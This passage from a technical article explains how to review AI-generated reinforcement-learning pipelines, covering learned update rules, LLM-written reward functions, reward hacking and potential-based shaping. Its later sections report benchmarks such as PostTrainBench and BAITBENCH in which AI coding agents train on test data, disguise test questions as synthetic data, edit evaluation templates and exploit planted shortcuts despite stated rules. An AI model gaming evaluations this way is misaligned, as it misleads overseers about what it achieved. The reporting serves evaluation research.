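Reading the code also turned up a likely reason why the winner for Walker2d did badly on other tasks. It switched strategy after fixed numbers of training steps, while more successful programs tied such changes to the fraction of training completed. It improved performance on only two of eight other tasks, whereas winners from three other tasks improved it on six or seven. Its score on Walker2d did not reveal this problem. The fixed thresholds may not be the whole explanation, since this is only one program and a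 later search replaced it.

The scoring code can be worth reading for the same reason. On MountainCar, the team's unmodified DQN program failed with every seed, but the normalisation gave it a fitness of 0.908 out of 1.

### A formula that comes with a guarantee

Reading a rule can sometimes show that it has a useful property on every task. The best example is *mirror learning*, a framework that Jakub Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2022. PPO, one of the most widely used algorithms, fits this framework. *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, by Lu, Kuba and colleagues, used the framework to search for new rules.

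Two quantities are needed. The *advantage* $A$ of an action is how much better it is than the current policy's average in the same situation. The *ratio* $r$ is the new policy's probability of choosing the action divided by the old policy's. Each update picks the new policy that maximises

$$\text{expected advantage} - \text{drift},$$

where the *drift function* is usually a penalty for changing the policy too much. If the drift function meets three conditions, and each update really finds the maximum, the policy's return never falls and converges to the best possible value. The conditions are that the drift is

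1. never negative,
2. zero when the policy doesn't change, and
3. flat at that point, meaning that its gradient is zero.

A policy that stays the same has an expected advantage of zero and, by the second condition, a drift of zero, so its total is zero. The maximum total is therefore at least zero, and since the drift is never negative, the new policy's expected advantage can't be negative either. The third condition ensures that the penalty doesn't cancel the benefit of a small step towards better actions.

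PPO's drift for a single action is

$$f(r, A) = \max\bigl(0,\ [\,r - \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,]\,A\bigr).$$

With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clip function leaves $r$ unchanged between 0.8 and 1.2 and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The outer maximum guarantees the first condition. At $r = 1$ the bracket is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the second condition holds. The bracket is also zero everywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, so the function is flat around $r = 1$ and the third condition holds.

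Suppose a language model proposed the simpler drift $(r-1)A$. It is zero at $r = 1$, but it fails the other two conditions. It can be negative, since it equals −1 when $r = 0.5$ and $A = 2$, and its slope at $r = 1$ is $A$, which is generally not zero.

An example shows what would go wrong. The robot can turn left or right and currently does each half the time. Turning left has an advantage of 2 and turning right an advantage of −2. The table shows the total for several new policies under both drift functions, averaged over the old policy's actions.

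| New chance of turning left | Expected advantage | PPO drift | Total with PPO | Drift $(r-1)A$ | Total with $(r-1)A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 50% (no change) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

With PPO, the robot gains by turning left more often, up to 60%. Beyond that, the penalty cancels any further gain, which keeps the update small. With $(r-1)A$, the drift always equals the expected advantage, so every policy has a total of zero, including the one that usually turns the wrong way. The objective therefore favors no policy, and the robot can't learn from it. The faulty formula would run without an error, but a reader could reject it in a minute without training an agent.

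Despite the guarantee, returns can still fall in practice because real programs estimate the advantages from samples and take a few gradient steps instead of finding the exact maximum. The guarantee also applies only to return under the pipeline's reward function. Under the function that rewarded the robot for standing on the waypoint, even a perfect mirror-learning algorithm would converge to a policy of standing there.

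### A network that researchers turned into a formula

Lu and colleagues replaced PPO's drift function with a small neural network and called the result Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). They trained the network with *evolution strategies*, a method in which they made many slightly different copies of the network, trained agents with each copy, and moved the weights towards the copies whose agents did best.

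The network is designed to meet the three conditions regardless of its weights. All its inputs are zero when $r = 1$, and because it lacks the constant terms that most networks add, zero inputs give a zero output. The last step subtracts a tiny number and replaces anything negative with zero, which keeps the output non-negative and flat around $r = 1$. A reviewer can confirm the guarantee from the design without interpreting the weights.

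The team then worked out what the network had learned. This was feasible because all its inputs are combinations of just two quantities, $r$ and $A$, so a single coloured map could show how strongly the rule pushes an action's probability up or down in every case. Two patterns stood out:

- **For actions that look bad**, PPO stops pushing the probability down once the ratio reaches 0.8. LPO pushes it back up if it falls much further, so the agent keeps trying such actions occasionally.
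- **For actions that look good**, PPO stops abruptly at a ratio of 1.2. LPO eases off gradually and ignores the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors.

Both patterns keep the agent's choices more varied, and measurements during training confirmed this. The map also showed sharp spikes near $r = 1$. Adding them to a hand-written version didn't help, so Lu and colleagues concluded that the spikes were probably a side effect of the network's design.

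The hand-written version, Discovered Policy Optimisation, has the drift function

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \max\bigl(0,\ (r-1)A - \alpha \tanh((r-1)A/\alpha)\bigr) & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\[2pt] \max\bigl(0,\ A\log r - \beta \tanh(A\log r/\beta)\bigr) & \text{if } A < 0, \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. The first line contains the faulty $(r-1)A$ from before. Near zero, $\alpha\tanh(x/\alpha)$ is almost exactly $x$, so subtracting it makes the function flat at $r = 1$, and the maximum removes negative values. All three conditions now hold.

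A reader can also calculate how far the rule lowers the probability of a bad action. The gradient changes sign where $\tanh^2(A \log r/\beta) = r$. With $A = -2$, that happens at a ratio of about 0.7, so the rule lowers the action's probability to roughly 70% of its old value and raises it again if it drops below that.

Across a set of simulated robots, the two-line formula, which a person can read and analyse, performed as well as the network it replaced and better than PPO, although LPO had been trained only on Ant. Lu and colleagues warn that the rule may have adapted to details of the particular PPO program they built on.

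### When a readable version is available

The researchers rewrote LPO by hand. Goldie and colleagues tested whether a program could do the same for other rules, and compared the results with rules that a language model wrote from the start. In the automatic rewriting, called *symbolic distillation*, they fed made-up inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs and had a program search for a formula that matched them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the language-model rules, starting each search from a good existing algorithm. They also copied trained networks into new networks of the same size or smaller. Their ratings are below, and they state that those for interpretability are subjective.

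| How the rule is produced | Interpretability | Ability to handle complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Train a network | Bad | Best |
| Copy the network into another network | Bad | Good |
| Symbolic distillation | Medium | Bad |
| Language model writes code | Good | Medium |

On LPO, symbolic distillation worked about as well as the original network. The formulas tend to contain many unexplained constants, so they rate only "medium" for interpretability. The language model's rules did worse on the tasks used in the search but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks.

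Symbolic distillation worked less well as the number of inputs grew. Goldie and colleagues applied it to a learned *optimiser*, the component that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. With eight inputs, one of the formulas produced invalid numbers on new tasks. For OPEN, an optimiser with more inputs, the search found only simple, almost constant formulas. The language model also did badly on OPEN, even though its prompt included the meaning of each input.

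Symbolic distillation was not attempted for rules with memory. The learned update rule of Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) has 19 inputs at every time step, so a formula covering 20 steps would need 380 variables.

These results come from only one search per method. Newer language models may also work better with many inputs than o3-mini, which dates from early 2025. Long formulas are likely to remain difficult, because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. A reviewer can reasonably ask for a formula if the network has two or three inputs, but that request is probably unrealistic for a network with twenty inputs and a memory.

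The rating for language models also needs some caution. Goldie and colleagues give the model credit for explaining its proposals in plain language, but an explanation can differ from the code, which is why Li and colleagues ignored the summaries.

Even a readable formula may take work to understand. Goldie's team adapted its language-model search from the system that found DiscoPOP, a formula for training language models on pairs of answers where people prefer one to the other. The Cambridge thesis *Reinforcement Learning for and with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DiscoPOP outperforms prominent human-designed alternatives. Unlike LPO, DiscoPOP didn't need translating from a network, but it is *non-convex*, meaning that its graph is not a simple bowl. Training can settle in a dip that isn't the lowest, so a reader can't predict the result just by finding the formula's minimum.

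### A network that nobody has turned into a formula

DiscoRL is the most successful learned rule so far and also one of the hardest to read. Its whole learning rule is a neural network, the *meta-network* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). An agent trained this way chooses actions and also makes predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning. Unlike the estimates in Q-learning, these predictions can come to represent anything that helps the agent learn.

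Training works on two levels. The agent acts for a while, and the meta-network receives its actions, rewards and predictions. The meta-network then outputs targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. The agent adjusts its weights $\theta$ to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

On the upper level, the program improves the meta-network's own weights $\eta$. After some updates the agent has new weights $\theta'$, which depend on $\eta$ because the meta-network set the targets. The program calculates how a small change in $\eta$ would have changed the return $J$ of the updated agent:

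$$\nabla_\eta J = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} J.$$

This is the *meta-gradient*. The program averages it over a large population of agents playing different games, moves $\eta$ a little in that direction, and repeats. The program makes each change only because it appeared to raise the return, so there are no design reasons to record, and even a complete run log would not explain a rule of this kind.

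The first version of the learning rule, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. According to the reading notes *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it reached an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on Atari and beat earlier hand-designed rules. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Disco57 also worked on games that were not in its training set. A second version, Disco103, learned from 103 environments and did better.

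To find out what the unlabelled predictions meant, Oh and colleagues compared them with what happened later in the game. The predictions contained information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would be. Lu and colleagues learned much more about LPO, because the map of LPO showed what the rule would do with any input, whereas this comparison shows only what information the predictions contain.

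Without a formula, people have to train agents with Disco103 to learn how it behaves in new conditions. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) did so on six games, with small networks and four million steps per agent. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, had the higher average score on four of them. Disco103 won clearly on Qbert, with 874 points to 409, and more narrowly on Seaquest. On Breakout, DQN scored 9.2 and Disco103 scored 1.6, barely above the 1.4 that agents achieved with an untrained meta-network.

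Breakout is one of the games from which Disco103 was originally learned. But the agents in that project received screen images, while Gaspard's received the 128 bytes of the console's memory and had much less training. The test therefore shows that Disco103's performance can depend heavily on conditions that nobody could have identified from the weights, not that Disco103 is a poor rule.

In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) needed more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs to study another new condition, in which an agent works with a partner that is also learning. In one navigation task, the pair's return rose by 1.07. But when the trained agent was paired again with the untrained version of its partner, its return was 0.12 lower than at the start, so it had not become more capable on its own. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained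 with Disco103 adapted better to unfamiliar partners than agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO, scoring 9.96 against 2.99.

Luo and Li trace part of this behaviour to Disco103 not accounting for how an agent's updates will change what its partner learns. If the rule had been a written formula, a reader could have seen before running any experiments that it had no term for the partner's learning.

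## Checking the generated reward function and observations

A sound learning rule can't make up for a faulty reward function or a missing observation. In a generated pipeline, the code that defines the reward and observations is usually short enough for a person to read in an afternoon.

### How a language model writes a reward

Most current methods descend from Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a task description and the code that defines the environment's states and actions, without any existing reward code. The search then ran for five rounds of four steps:

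1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
2. The program trains an agent with each working function.
3. It scores the agents with a *fitness function*, the benchmark's own measure of success, and picks the best.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function with a summary of its training, and writes 16 revisions.

The summary lists the value of every reward term at several points during training. If the waypoint bonus climbs while the docking reward stays at zero, these values can help GPT-4 identify which term to change. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness score, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

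One of their examples shows that this loop can fix some errors and leave others. A robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. The first version of the reward, as printed, adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip as a positive term, so the hand would get more reward by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaces this with a term that shrinks as the distance grows.

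The revised code still measures the rotation error as $|q \cdot g - 1|/2$, where $q$ and $g$ are lists of four numbers that encode the current and target orientations. Both $q$ and $-q$ describe the same orientation. If the object is at the target orientation but the simulator reports it as $-g$, then $q \cdot g$ is −1 and the error is 1, its maximum. An agent could still score well if the sign rarely flips, so reading the code is more likely to reveal the fault than running the search.

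Eureka is best known for the result that its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, but that figure seems to include ties. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%. The comparison otherwise favoured the human rewards, because it used training settings that worked well with them.

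A reviewer can't check a generated reward just by comparing it with one written by a human expert. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but still did much better than the experts' rewards on the fitness function.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function may not match what people want. In one experiment, a person replaced the automatic summary with written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting agent with videos of the original Eureka agent. A large majority preferred the agent trained with human comments, which ran a bit slower but more stably.

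### Completing a task as instructed

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) automated that kind of comment. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks and write a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 rates each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 based on images of the agent at work, and explains the rating. The program keeps the reward function with the highest average rating. GPT-5 then rewords at most one subtask and revises the reward code. Each search had five rounds, with four or eight candidates per round.

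Lee and colleagues measured a *success rate* and an *alignment rate*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rate comes from the benchmark's own test, such as whether a package ended up at its destination. For the alignment rate, a different model, GPT-4.1, used five videos of each policy to rate how well the behaviour followed the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop tasks: alignment | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
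|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human-written, detailed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success signal only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the human-written rewards on humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives 0.25 and 0.08 instead.)

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's agents succeeded more often, but RDA's followed the instructions better. In one task, the humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Eureka's agent threw the package. RDA's agent reached a success rate of 1.0 within the first two rounds, but its alignment rate was 0.30 because it leaned its torso against the package. By the end of the search, its alignment rate had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's agent.

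The repaired code is easy to read. It multiplies the reward for moving the box forward by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If the left hand has full contact (1) and the right has none (0), the average is 0.5 but the smaller value is 0, so pushing the box earns no reward.

However, the instruction never mentions hands. GPT-5 added "both hands" when it wrote the subtasks. Most people may want that, but someone who only cared about steady contact would have been satisfied with the leaning robot. The subtask list is effectively part of the specification, so a reviewer should compare it with the instruction before reading any reward code.

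Most of the gain came from analysing the behaviour visually. On two test tasks, adding this analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. However, the alignment figures are one language model's ratings, over three seeds per task. During the search, GPT-5 is also instructed to use the reward values as evidence for its ratings, so a faulty reward term could influence the rating that should expose it.

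### What the agent cannot observe

Eureka and RDA don't change the observations. LIMEN, by Jaswal and colleagues, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both a function that turns the simulator's state into observations and a function that computes the reward. LIMEN trains agents on each pair with three seeds and repeats this for 30 rounds. It groups the designs by number of observations and complexity of the reward code and keeps the best in each group, so that the search doesn't keep refining a single idea.

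Jaswal and colleagues then retrained the winners with ten seeds. Two of the five tasks show why both functions matter:

| Task | Both generated | Reward only | Observations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one object next to another on a grid | 99% | 19% | 99% |
| Keep a robot arm on a moving target | 45% | 70% | 0% |

On the grid, the default observations didn't include the objects' relative positions, and no reward could make up for that. The arm's default observations already included the necessary information, but a reward for success alone came too rarely to learn from. The joint search did worse than the reward-only search on the arm, apparently because it produced unnecessarily complicated observations. The joint search's best candidate had also scored 67% during the search, but its success rate fell by a third after retraining.

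A missing observation is most serious when it concerns a hazard, because a policy can't learn to respond to something it can't detect, whatever the reward function. A policy with memory may still respond correctly if an earlier observation gave a clue about the hazard.

Suppose a person blocks the robot's direct route to the dock on 5% of trips. The direct route is worth 6 points when it is clear, and a longer, safe route is worth 4. The table gives the average points per trip for two sizes of collision penalty.

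| Policy | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the direct route | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Always take the long route | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Take the long route only when a person is in the way | 5.9 | 5.9 |

A robot that can't detect the person has to either always drive straight on or always take the long route. With a collision penalty of 20, driving straight on earns more reward, although the robot hits someone on one trip in twenty. With a penalty of 100, the robot takes the long route even when nobody is there. A reviewer who read only the reward function would find a collision penalty in both cases and might conclude that the robot steers around people.

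LIMEN's design for a four-legged robot has the opposite problem. The robot must stay upright while the simulator pushes it sideways with a force of 150 to 400 newtons. Its 98 observations include the exact force of the current push and whether a push is under way. A real robot probably has no sensor for either. An engineer who moved this design to hardware would have to remove or estimate those inputs, and the policy would lose its most direct indication of a push, though it would still have readings such as tilt and speed.

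Jaswal and colleagues suggest that a future version could penalise large sets of observations, since LIMEN used 174 observations to pick up a single object. That would simplify the designs, but it might also remove safety information. An input that matters on one trip in a thousand hardly changes the average success rate, so the penalty would favour designs that omit it.

### When a bonus is worth more than the goal

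In the robot task, a bonus of 1 point for every step on the waypoint made parking there worth 100 points. A designer who noticed this might pay the point only when the robot *arrives* at the waypoint. But the robot can step off and back on, and collect a point every second step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is worth

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{0.0199} \approx 50.$$

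The dock is worth at most 10, so the best policy is to go back and forth forever. Cutting the bonus to 0.1 reduces the loop's value to about 5, but this fixes the problem only if the room is small enough. From 80 steps away, the dock is worth $10 \times 0.99^{80} \approx 4.5$, so the loop is still worth more.

In real projects, agents have earned rewards without doing the intended task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). In *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) gives the example of a soccer robot that earns a reward for touching the ball and vibrates against it without ever trying to score.

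The reward that LIMEN generated for its easiest task appears to have the same fault. The agent has 80 steps to pick up a blue pyramid. In the printed code, it earns 10 points for the pickup and 1 point for every step in which it faces the pyramid. If the pickup ends the episode, the agent can earn about 55 points by facing the pyramid for all 80 steps, far more than by picking it up. If the episode continues after the pickup, the agent can earn about 280 points by putting the pyramid down and picking it up again every second step.

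Jaswal and colleagues write that this reward preserves the correct optimal policy. The printed code, which is abridged, doesn't support that. Still, their agents picked up the pyramid in 99% of tests. Perhaps they settled on a good policy before discovering one that earned more reward, or perhaps they picked up the pyramid repeatedly, which would still count as success. A high success rate doesn't show that the reward function is correct, because agents might find the loop with longer training or a better learning rule.

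### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal are called *shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

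Let $s$ be the waypoint and $n$ the spot next to it. Stepping off earns $\gamma\Phi(n) - \Phi(s)$. Stepping back on earns $\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(n)$, which counts slightly less because it comes one step later. Together they are worth

$$\gamma\Phi(n) - \Phi(s) + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s) - \Phi(n)\bigr] = (\gamma^2 - 1)\,\Phi(s).$$

The neighbour's potential cancels. If the waypoint has a potential of 10, each loop *costs* the robot about 0.2 points, so looping gains nothing.

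The same cancellation happens on any route. Over $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the robot runs indefinitely, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. What remains depends only on the starting state, so every policy gets the same total and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This is also true when the potentials are negative, because although a loop then has a positive sum, the robot would collect the same total anywhere else.

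Generated code can resemble this formula and still get it wrong in two places. The first is the discount factor, which Parr notes people sometimes leave out. Suppose the potential is 20 at the waypoint and zero elsewhere. Without $\gamma$, the robot earns 20 points on arrival and loses them only if it leaves, so parking there (20 points) beats continuing to the dock (about 10). With $\gamma$, the robot loses 0.2 points for each step it stays parked, and over time these losses exactly cancel the gain.

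The end of the episode also needs checking, because the potential must be zero there. If the program stops after 80 steps with the robot on the waypoint and doesn't reset the potential to zero, the robot keeps $0.99^{80} \times 20 \approx 9$ points, nearly as much as the dock is worth.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, potential-based rewards are the only added rewards that are safe in every environment. A different bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but someone has to show that it is. On a simulated humanoid, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to the size of each term, which is useful when a language model chose the weights.

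The guarantee also means that faults in the original reward remain. If the robot earns 10 points for docking by any route, a potential on the waypoint may help it find the waypoint during training, but the best policy still skips the waypoint when there is a shortcut. To require the crossing, the designer has to give the 10 points only if the robot has crossed the waypoint, and include in its observations whether it has done so.

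### Why almost every proxy can go wrong

The original reward is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise one. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's expected returns under the proxy and the true reward. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

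$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. For example, looping at the waypoint earns more points under the arrival bonus than driving to the dock, but it never completes a trip.

Leaving something out of a proxy is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

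Such safe simplifications disappear once the robot can also choose actions at random, with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward rates all policies equally. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so if the two rewards weight these frequencies even slightly differently, some small change in the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Looking only at policies that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. Potential-based shaping is unhackable relative to the original reward because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

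This is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable reward need not lead to hacking, since training may never find the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, which starts from an existing *reference policy* under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that is worse than the reference under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove a guarantee for its repair method. The definition also suggests a practical test for a reviewer, which is whether the new robot completes more trips than the old one.

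Under either definition, a reviewer cannot certify a proxy just by reading it. Reading can reveal particular ways it could fail. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating the trained policy before deploying it.

### A procedure for the reviewer

For the robot, or any agent with a reward function in readable code, a reviewer could work through these checks:

1. **Compare the goals.** Write down what counts as success before opening the code. Then look for requirements that the generator added or dropped in its subtasks, reward or fitness function.
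2. **Read every reward term.** Check its sign, its size, and whether the agent can earn it once, repeatedly or at every step. A term worth $b$ per step can add up to $b/(1-\gamma)$. Check too whether large penalties per step would make it worthwhile to end the episode early, for instance by crashing.
3. **Test the loops.** Try parking at each bonus, stepping on and off it, undoing and redoing a subtask, and putting off the finish. A bonus $b$ that the agent can collect every $k$ steps is worth $b/(1-\gamma^k)$. Compare this with the discounted value of the goal from the *farthest* starting point. Then script both behaviours and run them through the actual reward code, since a calculation on paper can miss a cap or a reset.
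4. **Check the shaping.** Look for the discount factor and for a potential of zero at the end of every episode, including those that run out of time.
5. **Match observations to hazards.** List what could go wrong, such as a person on the route, a wet floor or a failing wheel. For each hazard, create two simulator states that differ only in whether it is present, and run the observation function on both. If the outputs are identical, the policy can't respond to the hazard unless it remembers an earlier clue. If they differ, check that the real robot has a sensor for that input and that the difference appears early enough to act on.

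These checks are much weaker when the reward is a learned model, such as a neural network trained on people's preferences. Such a model has no terms for a reviewer to read. The reviewer can still run scripted loops through it, but passing is weak evidence about behaviour nobody thought to script. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that fooled its reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

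The training data may not determine which reward function is correct. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses how several reward functions can fit the same data, and how combining different kinds of data can reduce this ambiguity. For example, if a robot's task were only demonstrated in an empty room, a reward function that penalises hitting people would fit the demonstrations as well as one that ignores people.

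The training curve may give no warning either. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. A reviewer therefore needs a separate measure of the outcome throughout training, such as counts of completed trips and collisions.

Anyone can read RDA's reward code, but RDA uses GPT-5's ratings to choose which version to keep. A policy that only looks right from the camera's angle could get the highest rating, and a reviewer would have to watch it from another angle to notice the problem.

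## Checking whether the score was earned

Most people who receive a generated pipeline won't read its reward code closely. They will accept the pipeline because its score is high, so it matters how often a generator gets a high score without doing the task.

Suppose the robot's score is the share of trips it completes in 20 test rooms, and the generator can open the file with their layouts and train the robot on those rooms. Even if the reward function were flawless and the robot did cross the waypoint and reach the dock, a score of 98% would be poor evidence of how it would perform in any other room. The robot that parks on the waypoint does have a faulty reward function, but an accurate count of its completed trips would reveal the fault.

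Researchers use the term reward hacking both for a generator that games the evaluation and for a trained agent that exploits its reward. A reviewer can detect the parking robot's exploit by reading the reward function, but has to check the training data, the evaluation code and the run log to find out whether a generator trained on the test rooms.

### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a job that AI companies normally give to teams of experts. The agent receives a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and must train it to do well on one benchmark. The agent has ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, with internet access but no starter code or data. There are four base models and seven benchmarks, which include tests of mathematics, programming, science and *function calling*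 (writing a correct command for another program). The agent may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for violations, and any run it flags gets the base model's original score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train a model to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tried on it. The agent searched for training data and wrote a filter listing more than 70 function names from the benchmark to keep the test problems out. Its first training run timed out, so it cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000. After two more rounds of training and a fix for a missing configuration file, the model solved 37.3% of the benchmark problems. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees for the agent.

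Nearly all the agents' training was supervised, meaning the model imitates example answers. Only Claude-based agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. But the ways of gaming the evaluation hardly depend on the learning method.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' developers. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for the developer's version, which also has to be good at many other things. In an earlier benchmark based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the best agents recovered 46% of the speedup people had achieved,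 even when the agents were given hints.

Much of the legitimate gain is also less impressive than it seems. The untrained models score 18.1% when the prompt includes a few worked examples, because they can often produce the right answer but otherwise give it in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expect that an agent could reach around 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers.

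### Breaking rules that the agent has restated

Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents and had a language model audit the code, training scripts and data of every run. The audit found widespread violations, with 23 flags across five agents, even though all the agents had shown in their written reasoning that they knew the rule against training on test data. Some had trained on the test set itself, and others had put test questions into data that they described as synthetic. A less obvious method was to study which test questions the model got wrong and write training examples for those. One agent gave up on training and submitted the developer's finished model.

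Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs (14%). Eight of the 12 concerned the Python benchmark, on which it had only 12 runs (four base models, three times each). If each of those eight flags belongs to a different run, Opus 4.6 broke the rules in two thirds of its runs on that benchmark. An average over many tasks can therefore hide a serious problem with the one task a reviewer cares about.

Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule violation because the best agent also broke the rules most often. Their results give this limited support. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, with 21.6%, and had no flags, while two of the agents that broke the rules scored only about 10%.

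Some violations look more like mistakes. The site that hosts the function-calling benchmark labels part of the data "train" although it contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on it for three of the four base models. The 89% result came from the same agent on the same benchmark. Its score was published, so the judge didn't flag that run, but a reviewer would still want to see the training data before relying on the score. The same agent also noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, then did so four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the text the agent could see.

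The public PostTrainBench leaderboard also needed corrections. According to the benchmark's changelog, the team repeated the affected runs of five agents in March 2026 because the agents had edited the chat template, the fixed text that separates the messages in a conversation. The evaluation was supposed to keep this text constant so that only training could raise the score.

### Optional shortcuts in the data

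PostTrainBench can count only the violations that its judge detects. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden test set to show whether a gain is real. In each task, the agent must write a program that predicts a target value from a table of artificial data with 50 numeric columns. The agent can score its program on a public test set any number of times. The public set contains a deliberately planted shortcut that the hidden set lacks.

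In one task, every row belongs to an *entity*, such as a particular user or device, and the target is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\beta^\top x$ is the part predictable from the 50 columns $x$, and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for entity $e$, unrelated to the columns. For example, in a fleet of delivery robots, $x$ could describe a trip, $y$ how long it takes, and $b_e$ how slow robot $e$ is. The same robots appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can estimate each robot's offset from its past trips. The hidden test contains only new robots, so those estimates are useless there.

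In another task, the rows of the public test have near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target. In the remaining task, the targets are random, like coin flips, so no program can do better than 50% without cheating, and the right response is to report that.

Seven agents each did 180 runs. In half of the runs, the prompt contained only an instruction to get the best score. In the other half, it included a validity rule with a warning against shortcuts such as duplicates and entity overlap. The table gives the share of runs that two language-model judges classified as reward hacking.

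| Agent | Score only | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
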